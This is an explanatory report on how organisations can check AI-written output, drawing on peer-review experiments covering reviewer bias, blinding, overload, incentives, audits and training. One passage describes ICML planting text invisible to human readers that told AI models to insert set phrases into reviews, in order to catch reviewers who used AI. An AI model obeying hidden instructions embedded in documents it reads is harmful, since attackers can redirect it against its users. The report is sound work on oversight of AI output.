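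### Who reads the whole, and what to attach

One named person should be responsible for the whole output, even when others check its parts. Suppose a reviewer who concentrates on one part finds 40% of the errors visible there, and someone who reads everything finds 29% of all errors, including those visible only when two parts are read together. If 30% of errors are of that second kind, as assumed earlier, one round of part reviewers catches 28% of all errors. A second round raises this to 45% if its misses are independent of the first round's. If one person instead spends the second round's reading time on the whole output, the total rises to 49%, even though that person finds fewer of the errors within any single part.

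Each part's reviewer can help the person responsible for the whole by listing what that part assumes about the others. In the drug report, the reviewer of the recommendations would write "assumes that the trial included patients over 75", and the person responsible for the whole would compare that with the trial's exclusions. If the output is too long for anyone to read in full, that person can read the summary, the conclusions and these lists. This is weaker than a full reading because reviewers may miss some of the assumptions.

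The organisation should assign the most important comparisons by name and attach the records that each one needs:

| Comparison to assign | Record to attach | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against each part | The full output | A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence |
| Reported numbers against calculated ones | The code and its saved output | Invented or miscopied results |
| Reported experiments against all those run | A complete log, including discarded runs | Selective reporting |
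| Data described against data used | The data files and the code that loads them | Undisclosed changes to the data |
| Claims against their sources | The cited passages | Citations that do not support the claim |

Records that a computer saves automatically are better evidence than an AI system's own account of its work, which may leave out the same things as the finished document. These records can run to thousands of lines, so the organisation should have each claim in the output linked to the part of the record that supports it. A reviewer checking for selective reporting also needs a list of every experiment run, because links from the reported claims will not lead to experiments that were left out.

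## Choosing reviewers and limiting shared bias

After deciding what each reviewer will check, an organisation has to choose the reviewers and decide what they will know about an output before they judge it. Both choices affect whether the reviewers' mistakes cancel out. Averaging their judgements reduces random errors, which differ from one reviewer to the next, but not a bias they all share.

Suppose an AI-written report deserves 5 out of 10. Each reviewer's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and every reviewer also adds a point because the report reaches the conclusion they hoped for. For the average of *k* reviewers:

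typical error = √(1² + 1.5² / k)

The typical error is 1.8 points with one reviewer, 1.3 with three and 1.1 with ten, and it never falls below 1 however many reviewers of the same kind are added. To get below 1, the organisation has to change who reviews or what they see.

### When reviewers like the conclusion

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether reviewers are less careful when a paper reports a positive result. They fabricated two versions of a clinical trial report, identical except for whether the treatment made a difference, and planted the same errors in both. The study covered 210 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from EASE, an association of science editors, reports that reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication, rated its identical methods section higher, and found fewer of its errors.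 Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

Reviewers reported half as many errors when the conclusion was welcome, which matters more for checking AI output than a bias in verdicts would. They may have looked less hard, or noticed errors and not reported them. The disappointing result may also have made reviewers search for an explanation, so that scrutiny rose in one group instead of falling in the other. The trial had no neutral version to show which group's scrutiny changed.

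If a welcome conclusion halved the 29% detection rate from the *BMJ* trial, three reviewers would catch 37% of errors instead of 64%, and it would take seven reviewers to catch at least 64% again. Reviewers would also miss more errors in the outputs where a mistake could do the most harm. For example, a company that wants to release a new AI system will welcome a report that the system passed its safety tests.

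Applying the result to AI output means extrapolating from one fabricated manuscript in one medical specialty. Studies of real manuscripts are less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between submitted studies with positive and negative results. The adjusted odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive studies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so a sizeable preference for positive results remains possible. The study also measured which papers were published, not how many errors reviewers found.

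### When reviewers expect the model to be right

Reviewers with no stake in an AI system's answer may still go easy on it because they know the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each participant got 48 two-answer questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. Half the participants also had a list of research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

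GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants were right on 74% without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them, so someone who copied every suggestion would have done about as well. This means participants rejected about one right answer for every wrong answer they caught.

Researching GPT-4's answers also made participants more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Some increase is reasonable after a search that finds no contradiction. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure should be 83% sure after finding no contradiction and 27% sure after finding one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, their confidence should fall to about 60%. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to not finding a contradiction. One wrote that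 no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading online sources could have had a large effect.

GPT-4's suggestions may have failed to help because many were poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

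Recchia and colleagues also offer a less encouraging explanation for why Bowman and colleagues' participants outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. That strategy beats either party alone, but it catches the chatbot's mistakes only where the person already knows better. On the exam questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered incorrectly (5.6), but this is weak evidence for the explanation, since people probably also talk longer about hard questions.

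Emerson's reviewers and Recchia's freelancers had different reasons to favour a conclusion, but in either case, adding reviewers who start with the same belief will not correct it. As AI models become more accurate, reviewers will have more reason to trust them, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

### Experts, generalists and distance from the work

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a field experiment on choosing reviewers, run with a US medical school that was inviting short research proposals on hormone-related disease. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers, some who had published on the disease and some who had no connection with it. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the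 proposals or who else was reviewing them.

The researchers measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing subject keywords that a professional librarian assigned to the proposal with the keywords of the reviewer's publications. The closest reviewers gave scores about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, after adjusting for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, the closeness itself must have caused the gap. The gap is large compared with the 1.7-point standard deviation that remained after the same adjustments. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals an average of more than 30 places in the ranking.

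The researchers suggest that experts give lower scores because they notice more problems. Seeing why a proposal won't work may take knowledge of the field, even when any scientist can see its promise. If reviewers further from the field were merely less certain, their scores would be more scattered but not higher on average. The researchers also found no sign that experts were marking down rivals.

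However, the experiment did not measure whether the experts' criticisms were right. Experts may simply hold work in their own field to a higher standard. The evidence on AI output is even weaker. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not do significantly better. But the participants were freelancers, probably including few specialists, so the result is little evidence of what a surgeon would catch in an answer about surgery.

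We can reasonably infer that an organisation looking for errors should usually send each output to someone close to its subject. If it also compares scores, each output needs a similar mix of reviewers from inside and outside its subject. Otherwise, a report could score almost a point higher only because outsiders reviewed it.

Choosing experts will not remove a bias that experts and outsiders share. In the same experiment, scores rose slightly with a proposal's novelty at first, then fell sharply for the most novel proposals. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been worse. But if reviewers misjudged them, close and distant reviewers both did, and averaging their scores would have preserved the mistake.

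### Hiding who or what produced the output

Knowing who wrote a paper can greatly change reviewers' verdicts. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice* with a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it, and 534 sent in reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review.

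With Smith's name on the paper, 22.6% of these reviewers recommended rejection. With no name, 48.2% did, and with Inoua's name, 65.4% did. If reviewers judge independently once they have seen the name, a panel that decides by majority makes the gap wider:

| Name on the paper | One reviewer rejects | Majority of 3 rejects | Majority of 11 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 13% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 47% | 45% |
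| Inoua | 65% | 72% | 86% |

An organisation might take the larger panel's consistency as a sign of accuracy, when it would mostly reflect the name. Smith's name even made reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions. But this was one paper with an unusually famous author, so the effect is probably close to the largest to expect.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found a smaller effect across a whole computer-science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. For those two, the odds of giving a positive review were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university and 2.10 times as high if it came from a top company. If 40% of reviewers would recommend a paper without knowing its origin,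 multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise that to 58%.

The two groups of reviewers had also bid for papers under different conditions, so part of the difference may come from which reviewers read which papers. *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Reviewers who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions. Similarly, of the people who replied to Huber's invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. If an organisation lets reviewers choose their work, it should hide the source before they choose.

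Hiding names seems to do much less for error detection. It made no measurable difference in the *BMJ* trial by Godlee and colleagues, or in a trial by Okike and colleagues (2016) that used much more prestigious names. Okike's team sent 119 reviewers a fabricated manuscript containing five subtle errors and supposedly written by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not, but both groups found similar numbers of errors. Both groups averaged fewer than one error, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Bias Found; Prestigious Scientists Publish Papers More Easily*, so a famous name had little room to lower the count. But Emerson's reviewers also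 averaged fewer than one error, and the welcome conclusion still halved their count.

Other trials have mixed results. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), McNutt, Evans and colleagues had editors rate reviews on a five-point scale. Reviews by people who could not see the authors' names scored 3.5, compared with 3.1 for the others. Boudreau reports that the manuscripts' authors saw no difference in quality, and that two later trials found differences of only about a tenth of a point. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little favouritism to remove.

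At a conference on decision-making, Pleskac and colleagues (2025) had reviewers score all 530 submitted abstracts with and without the authors' names. Visible names helped senior researchers, but neither set of scores predicted which accepted talks observers would rate highly. Pleskac concludes in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* that hiding names reduces some inequities but is "not a cure-all".

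Hiding authors' names can make peer review look less reliable. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compared reviews at ICLR before and after the conference began hiding names in 2018. Scores fell for the third of papers with the most prestigious authors, although acceptances barely changed. Reviewers also disagreed more, probably because they could no longer rely on the same reputations. The papers they rejected later received fewer citations than those rejected the year before, which suggests that the screening may have improved even as agreement fell. Other changes between the two years could have contributed to these differences.

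Reviewers often work out who wrote a paper even when the names are hidden. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review* that Boudreau describes, they guessed correctly about 46% of the time. People who check AI output every day may also learn to recognise a model from its style.

The study by Recchia and colleagues can't show what hiding an AI system's identity would do, because all the participants knew that a usually reliable model had written the answers. Going by the trials on papers, hiding the model's name should make verdicts fairer but probably won't help reviewers find many more errors. It could also deprive them of useful information, such as that a certain model often invents citations. The organisation can keep most of the benefit of that information by using a model's record to decide how many people review its output and what they check, without telling them which model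 it was.

Warning reviewers about a possible bias is a poor substitute for hiding its source. Boudreau describes a trial in which John and colleagues (2019) told some reviewers about the authors' financial conflicts of interest. Reviewers said such conflicts mattered and they could correct for them, but the disclosure did not change their ratings. A label such as "AI-generated, check carefully" may therefore achieve little.

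### Holding back the model's answer

Emerson's trial suggests asking reviewers to judge an output's methods before they learn its conclusion. This is an inference, because the trial compared two conclusions and did not test hiding the conclusion. Giving reviewers the summary and conclusions last would be an easy way to try this with a long report.

Asking reviewers to commit to an opinion before they see an AI's answer does not seem to be enough. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they had not yet done any research, so most were probably guessing. A guess gives people little reason to resist a confident answer. It might work better for reviewers to do their research and reach a judgement before seeing the model's answer, but the study did not test that order.

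Some evidence supports showing reviewers arguments for each possible answer. In a preliminary experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed hard questions with a chatbot. They were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The model alone scored 75%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the study, reports that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. The method may therefore be most useful where missing an error is much worse than investigating a false alarm.

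It is less clear whether reviewers should see how confident the model is. The extended version lists uncertainty estimates among the remedies other researchers have proposed for confirmation bias, along with delaying the model's answer. Seeing a low confidence figure could help reviewers decide where to look, but a high one could discourage them from looking, particularly if the model is often confidently wrong. Since the experiments did not vary the model's stated confidence, an organisation has to rely on judgement or run its own test. A cautious option is to use the figure when assigning reviewers but show it to them only after they have reported.

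Holding back the answer also takes more time, because the reviewer has to redo some of the model's work. This is impractical for an entire 50-page report, but a reviewer can use the original data to recalculate the two or three numbers that a decision depends on, and then open the report to see whether they match.

### Mixing backgrounds on purpose

If reviewers share a bias because they have similar training or want the same outcome, the organisation can include someone who doesn't share it. Suppose three reviewers all welcome a report's conclusion, and each finds 14.5% of its errors, half the *BMJ* rate. Together they find 37%. Replacing one of them with a sceptic who finds 29% raises the total to 48%. Adding a fourth reviewer who also welcomes the conclusion would require another review and raise the total only to 47%.

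These figures are illustrative and assume that the sceptic is as skilled as the others. Aczel and colleagues report that reviewers make more positive decisions about authors who share their gender, country or scientific lineage, which is some evidence that similarity makes reviewers lenient. The studies behind that finding measured decisions, not errors. An organisation might reasonably infer that the team that built an AI system should not supply all the reviewers of the system's output. AI reviewers can add variety too, although they may share weaknesses with one another and with the system they are checking.

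Variety has a drawback if it means replacing people who understand the work. Boudreau and colleagues found evidence that the ranking by close experts was more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, particularly among the best proposals. Outsiders' favourable scores can therefore outweigh an expert's objection. Merging reviewers' lists of defects instead of averaging their scores avoids this problem.

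Differences among reviewers are therefore most useful when all of them are able to judge the work. For an AI-written safety report, the reviewers might be an engineer from another team, a statistician and someone who would prefer to delay the release. To find out whether its reviewers still share a bias, the organisation can repeat Emerson's experiment by planting the same errors in two versions of a report, one with a welcome conclusion and one without. If reviewers find far fewer errors in the welcome version, adding more people like them is a poor way to catch the errors they miss.

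## Getting reviewers to do the work

The estimates so far assume that everyone who receives an output reads it properly. In the *BMJ* trial by Godlee and colleagues, only 221 of the 420 reviewers who received the paper sent back a report, and they commented on 25% of its weaknesses on average. The average across all 420 was 13%. An organisation that employs its reviewers will get more replies, but those who reply may not have read carefully, particularly if they have too much to read.

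### More papers and AI-written reviews

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 (Wikipedia, *International Conference on Machine Learning*) and 24,661 in 2026 (ICML fact sheet, 2026). If the total time careful reviewers could spare had stayed the same, each paper would have received about a quarter as much of it in 2026 as in 2023.

Reviewers for the 2026 ICLR conference had two weeks to review five papers each, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which cites an article in *Nature*. Many of them used AI. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the conference's reviews through a detector sold by Pangram. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR (2025) requires reviewers to disclose any use of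 AI and holds them responsible for what the AI writes.

Pangram has an interest in finding a lot of AI text, but human writing mislabelled as AI-generated can't explain the result. Emi also ran the detector on the conference's reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were common, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. There were more than 10,000 of those reviews, according to Plagiarism Today. With no errors in 10,000 reviews, the true error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would mean at most about 23 false results among the 75,800 reviews from 2026.

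The 2022 test does not show how well the detector distinguishes between reviews that AI wrote from scratch and reviews that AI wrote up from a reviewer's own notes. Emi argues that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, against 4.1 for human ones. But the difference could also arise because lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI.

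The main danger for distributed review is that several reviewers of the same output consult similar models. ICLR had about four reviews per paper, so if the AI-generated ones were spread at random, about one paper in five had at least two. Two reviewers who paste the same paper into the same model may add little more than one would.

### How overload can feed itself

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, use a mathematical model to argue that overloaded review attracts weaker submissions. In the model, authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are. Submitting to a leading journal costs an author *c*, and publication there is worth *v*. An author whose chance of acceptance is *a* gains from submitting only if:

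v × a > c, or a > c / v

If publication is worth five times the effort of submitting, authors submit when they have more than a 20% chance of acceptance. Careful reviewing therefore gives reviewers fewer papers to read, because people with weak papers expect rejection and don't submit them.

Noisy reviewing weakens this deterrent. Suppose a journal accepts any paper whose review score passes a fixed bar, and scores differ from true quality by a random error:

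| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of acceptance, paper one point below the bar | Chance of acceptance, paper one point above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2% | 98% |
| 1 point | 16% | 84% |
| 2 points | 31% | 69% |

The weaker paper's author finds it worthwhile to submit when the review error is two points, but not when it is one point or less. In the full model, the journal also adjusts its acceptance threshold to fill its pages, and noisier reviews still lead more authors to submit.

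The extra submissions then make reviews worse, because editors have to either ask their best reviewers to do more or use less accurate ones. Worse reviews encourage further submissions. Bergstrom and Gross think the cycle normally settles at a heavier load instead of continuing until everyone submits everything. Having more journals makes the cycle worse, since authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere for new reviews.

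This is a theory about incentives, and it assumes that heavier loads make reviews less accurate. ICML's organisers give the same reason for concern about noisy scores, but their agreement is not a measurement of the effect. Submissions have also grown because the field has grown and because AI has made papers easier to produce. In the model, the effect of AI corresponds to a lower *c*, which increases submissions even if reviews stay as accurate as before.

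Something similar could happen inside an organisation. A team that can generate a report in minutes loses little by sending it for checking, and if checkers are rushed, a weak report has a fair chance of passing. Bergstrom and Gross expect that a journal would lose good authors to its competitors if it made submission more burdensome, but an employer can require its teams to check their own work first, and can return a report unread if they haven't.

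In the one-journal version of the model, returning poor submissions without review helps authors, readers and reviewers. Journals that share reviewers are likely to return too few, since each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests but bears only part of the burden on reviewers. Teams that share a checking department have the same incentive to overuse it. Charging each team's budget for the hours spent checking its outputs would let the team see how much that checking costs.

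### Paying reviewers and shortening deadlines

Journals mostly rely on volunteers, so they can't raise wages when reviewers are scarce. Two field experiments show what modest payments can do.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly divided 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. With the usual six-week deadline, the median reviewer took 47.8 days. A four-week deadline cut this to 35.5 days, and adding $100 for meeting that deadline cut it to 27.2. The journal told a fourth group that it would publish their turnaround times. This had a smaller effect overall but worked comparatively well on tenured professors.

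*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*. Offering reviewers $250 raised the share of invitations that led to a completed review from about 42% to 50%, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. For every 100 invitations, the journal would pay about $12,500 for 50 reviews, but it would have received about 42 of them without paying. Each additional review would therefore cost roughly $1,600. The trial was only quasi-randomised, so its result is a little less reliable than that of the first experiment.

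Neither experiment measurably changed the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' judgements. This fits Boudreau's broader conclusion that changes to peer review often affect reviewers' behaviour more than their decisions. But neither journal planted errors in the papers, so the results can't rule out a change in how many errors reviewers caught.

The deadline experiment doesn't show that people employed to check AI output can safely be given less time per report. A journal reviewer who takes 48 days spends most of them on other things, so a shorter deadline mainly reduces the waiting. Someone who checks AI output all day has no such waiting time, so cutting their allowance from an hour per report to 40 minutes would reduce the time they spend reading.

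The payments also rewarded people for finishing, but paid staff rarely fail to finish. A checker paid $20 per report would earn $20 an hour by spending an hour reading each one, and $80 an hour by skimming four. Paying for every flag would encourage false alarms. Paying only for confirmed errors avoids both problems, but checkers might concentrate on errors that are easy to find and prove. Bergstrom and Gross suggest prizes for the best reviews, which neither experiment tested. An hourly wage with enough time for each output is the safer starting point.

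### Time and accountability

More time seems to help up to a point. Black and colleagues (1998), in *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, found that review quality rose with time spent up to three hours, but not beyond. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, came closer to measuring detection in their study of programmers who reviewed their own work. Slower reviewing removed a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for differences in ability. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code.

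Neither study randomly assigned reading times, so part of the pattern may come from careful people choosing to work slowly. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, however long they spend. Among the 260 readers of the stem-cell trial, even published researchers who spent at least the median time missed most of the discrepancies.

Another way to get reviewers to make an effort is to hold them answerable for the result. The early experiments studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, Mosier and colleagues (1996) had students and commercial pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids. Bodkin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who see themselves as accountable check more and show less of this bias than people who don't. But those who felt accountable may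 have been more careful to begin with.

Later work tested accountability more directly, with mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants made fewer automation-related errors when they were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier and colleagues, 1998), imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference, though, again, the pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

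Professional checkers probably resemble the pilots more than the students. They already know they are responsible for their work, so a reminder or a signature box may add nothing. Asking them to justify particular decisions might do more, because they would have to know why they passed an output. None of these experiments involved reading long documents, however, so this approach is reasonable to try but unproven.

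### Asking people to explain the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the October 2026 paper by Bodkin and colleagues, builds a formal procedure on this idea. It starts from evidence that human review of software is becoming less thorough. The researchers counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to about 1.4 (36% of the earlier rate) for changes with detectable AI use and about 1.8 (46%) for other changes.

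Reviewers may still have been doing as much work as before. Over the same period, the code that a typical regular contributor submitted in a quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. Multiplying that increase by the fall in comments per line gives roughly the same number of comments per contributor as before, or slightly more. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of code, but it suggests that reviewers spread a similar number of comments over nearly three times as much code. At Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour, a careful reading of one contributor's quarterly output would have taken 31 hours at the start of the period and 89 at the end.

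Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention. Reviewers may have less to say about cleaner code, and the line counts include automatically generated files. The fall in comments on changes without detected AI use is hard to interpret too, since many AI tools leave no trace. The share of those changes that received any human review stayed near 80%. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, although the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

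Under the proposal, independent auditors select a piece of research or engineering and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, those people explain how the work was designed, what it does, how it can fail and what its results mean. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. If they can't explain something important, they fail, and the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything.

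Follow-up questions matter in this procedure. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team has built software that picks the best version of a model from many test runs. Someone has reviewed every change, and the team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The leader says the software excludes it, but the code fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened.

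The auditors would examine only a sample. If they choose it at random, the formula for several reviewers finding an error also gives the chance that at least one audit finds a failure, with the share of work that would fail in place of each reviewer's detection rate:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
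| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise half, and 5% of the work would fail, a 90% chance of finding at least one failure takes 91 audits, about twice as many. One failure is enough to reveal a problem but not to measure its size.

Nobody has tried the procedure, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a pilot of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot would measure how much time the audits take and whether auditors agree with one another. But if it found few failures, it couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the audits had missed gaps in their understanding.

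An audit also tests understanding, which is different from correctness. In the paper's second example, an engineer who analysed an odd result incorrectly still passes, because the engineer can explain what was done and recognises the flaw. So more audits would not necessarily reduce errors. They might do so indirectly if people study their work more closely because they might be audited. The authors expect this, but there is no direct evidence for it.

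An organisation could try a cheaper version in which a manager picks a few approved reports each month and asks each report's reviewer which claims they checked, what they compared them with and what would have made them reject the report. Someone who had passed the report to a chatbot would probably struggle to answer. Ten minutes per report would be manageable. To test whether the interviews help, the organisation could announce them to a random half of its reviewers and then compare how many planted errors each half caught.

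### Caps, duties and penalties

Conferences have also tried to limit how many papers they receive. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions in 2027 and requires a video of an author explaining each paper, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. The submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The video resembles a comprehension audit, but nobody questions the author, who could read out an AI-written script.

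Submissions doubled despite the rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier conferences. The cap may have kept some out, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many.

Other caps are looser. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 submissions per author in 2027, and ICLR allows 20. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded 20 the year before, so that limit can directly affect very few people. A second ICLR rule may matter more. It limits new authors to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no such reviewer, and about 40% of those came from people with several such papers. Even if the rule had removed all of that 40%, total submissions would have fallen by only about 8%.

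ICLR's organisers admit that the rule has drawbacks. Some of the papers it targets were excellent, and it gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher who contributed nothing as a co-author. A cap on the number of AI outputs inside an organisation could have similar side effects, such as teams combining several reports into one long one. A limit on pages or claims would be harder to get around.

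Conferences can also require authors to review. For 2026, ICML requires at least one author of each submission to agree to review, unless none of them is qualified. One author can fill this role for at most two submissions. Under this rule, the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers, but some of those reviewers may not want to do the job. ICML has not published how many errors reviewers recruited this way find.

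ICML has punished reviewers who broke its rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the conference caught some who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers added text to each paper, invisible to human readers, that told AI models to include two particular phrases in any review. They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident, and a person checked every match. They found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. ICML rejected 497 papers for which these people were the designated reviewers.

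The 1% is a minimum, because the trick was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, models did not always follow the instruction, and it worked mainly on reviewers who pasted in the whole paper and copied the answer. Agarwal and colleagues hope that strong action will remind researchers to keep to agreed rules, but have no evidence yet that it changed anyone's behaviour. They also don't claim that the offending reviews were bad. A reviewer who skimmed the paper and wrote three vague sentences by hand would not have been punished.

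An employer might prefer to penalise reviewers who miss planted errors, since detecting errors is the work they were hired to do. This is unfair if the test has too few errors. A careful reviewer with the 29% detection rate of the *BMJ* trial has a 36% chance of missing all three errors in a three-error test. The chance of missing all ten in a ten-error test is about 3%, so a score of zero is good evidence that someone isn't reading only after about ten errors. Even then, the errors may have been unusually hard, so the employer should compare the score with those of other reviewers who received the same ones.

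## Training, checklists, specialists and discussion

Reviewers who read every page can still miss errors because they don't know what to look for. An organisation can train them, give them a checklist, add a specialist or have them discuss the work together. Researchers have tried all of these at journals and funding bodies, but few counted the errors that reviewers found. Most recorded editors' ratings of the reviews or the quality of the revised papers, and both can stay much the same even when reviewers find more errors.

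### Training

The *BMJ* trial that supplied the 29% detection rate, described by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, did count errors. After reviewers had read the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another received similar material to study at home, and a control group received no training. Reviewers received a second paper two to three months after the training, and a third at about six months to test whether any effect had lasted.

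| Average number of the nine major errors found | Control | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Third paper | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

In the second paper, the trained groups found about one more error than the control group, a statistically significant difference. They did not spend significantly longer on it, so the training seems to have improved how they read. In the third paper, the workshop group found 0.5 more errors than the control group and the self-study group found 0.7 more, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit was no longer apparent. But more than half of the estimated gain remained, and the gap narrowed mainly because the control group did better on the third paper. The benefit probably shrank, but the trial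 can't show by how much.

Training also changed the reviewers' verdicts. For the second paper, 92% of the self-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. For the third paper, 91% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right verdict on papers this bad, but the reviewers saw no sound papers, so training may simply have made them harsher.

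Other attempts to improve reviewers, all at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, showed no benefit. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two trials of about two years each. In the first, reviewers with poor or middling ratings received the editor's score for their review and a general description of a good review. Their later ratings fell by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's rose by 0.16. In the second, reviewers also saw the scores of others who had reviewed the same manuscript and an example of an excellent review. Their ratings rose by 0.06 points, compared with 0.12 for the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

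In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) let some new reviewers discuss each of their first three reviews with a mentor who was in the top 5% of the journal's reviewers and was reviewing the same manuscript. Over four years, the mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of five for review quality and the others 3.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.4 to 0.6.

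These results are weaker evidence against training than they seem. In the *BMJ* trial, the self-study group found 47% more errors than the control group in the second paper, yet its reviews scored only 0.29 points higher on a five-point quality scale. Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference under 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Callaham and colleagues designed their trials to detect differences of 1 point and 0.5 points, so they could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one in the *BMJ* trial. The mentoring trial doesn't rule out an improvement of that size either, because its interval includes 0.29.

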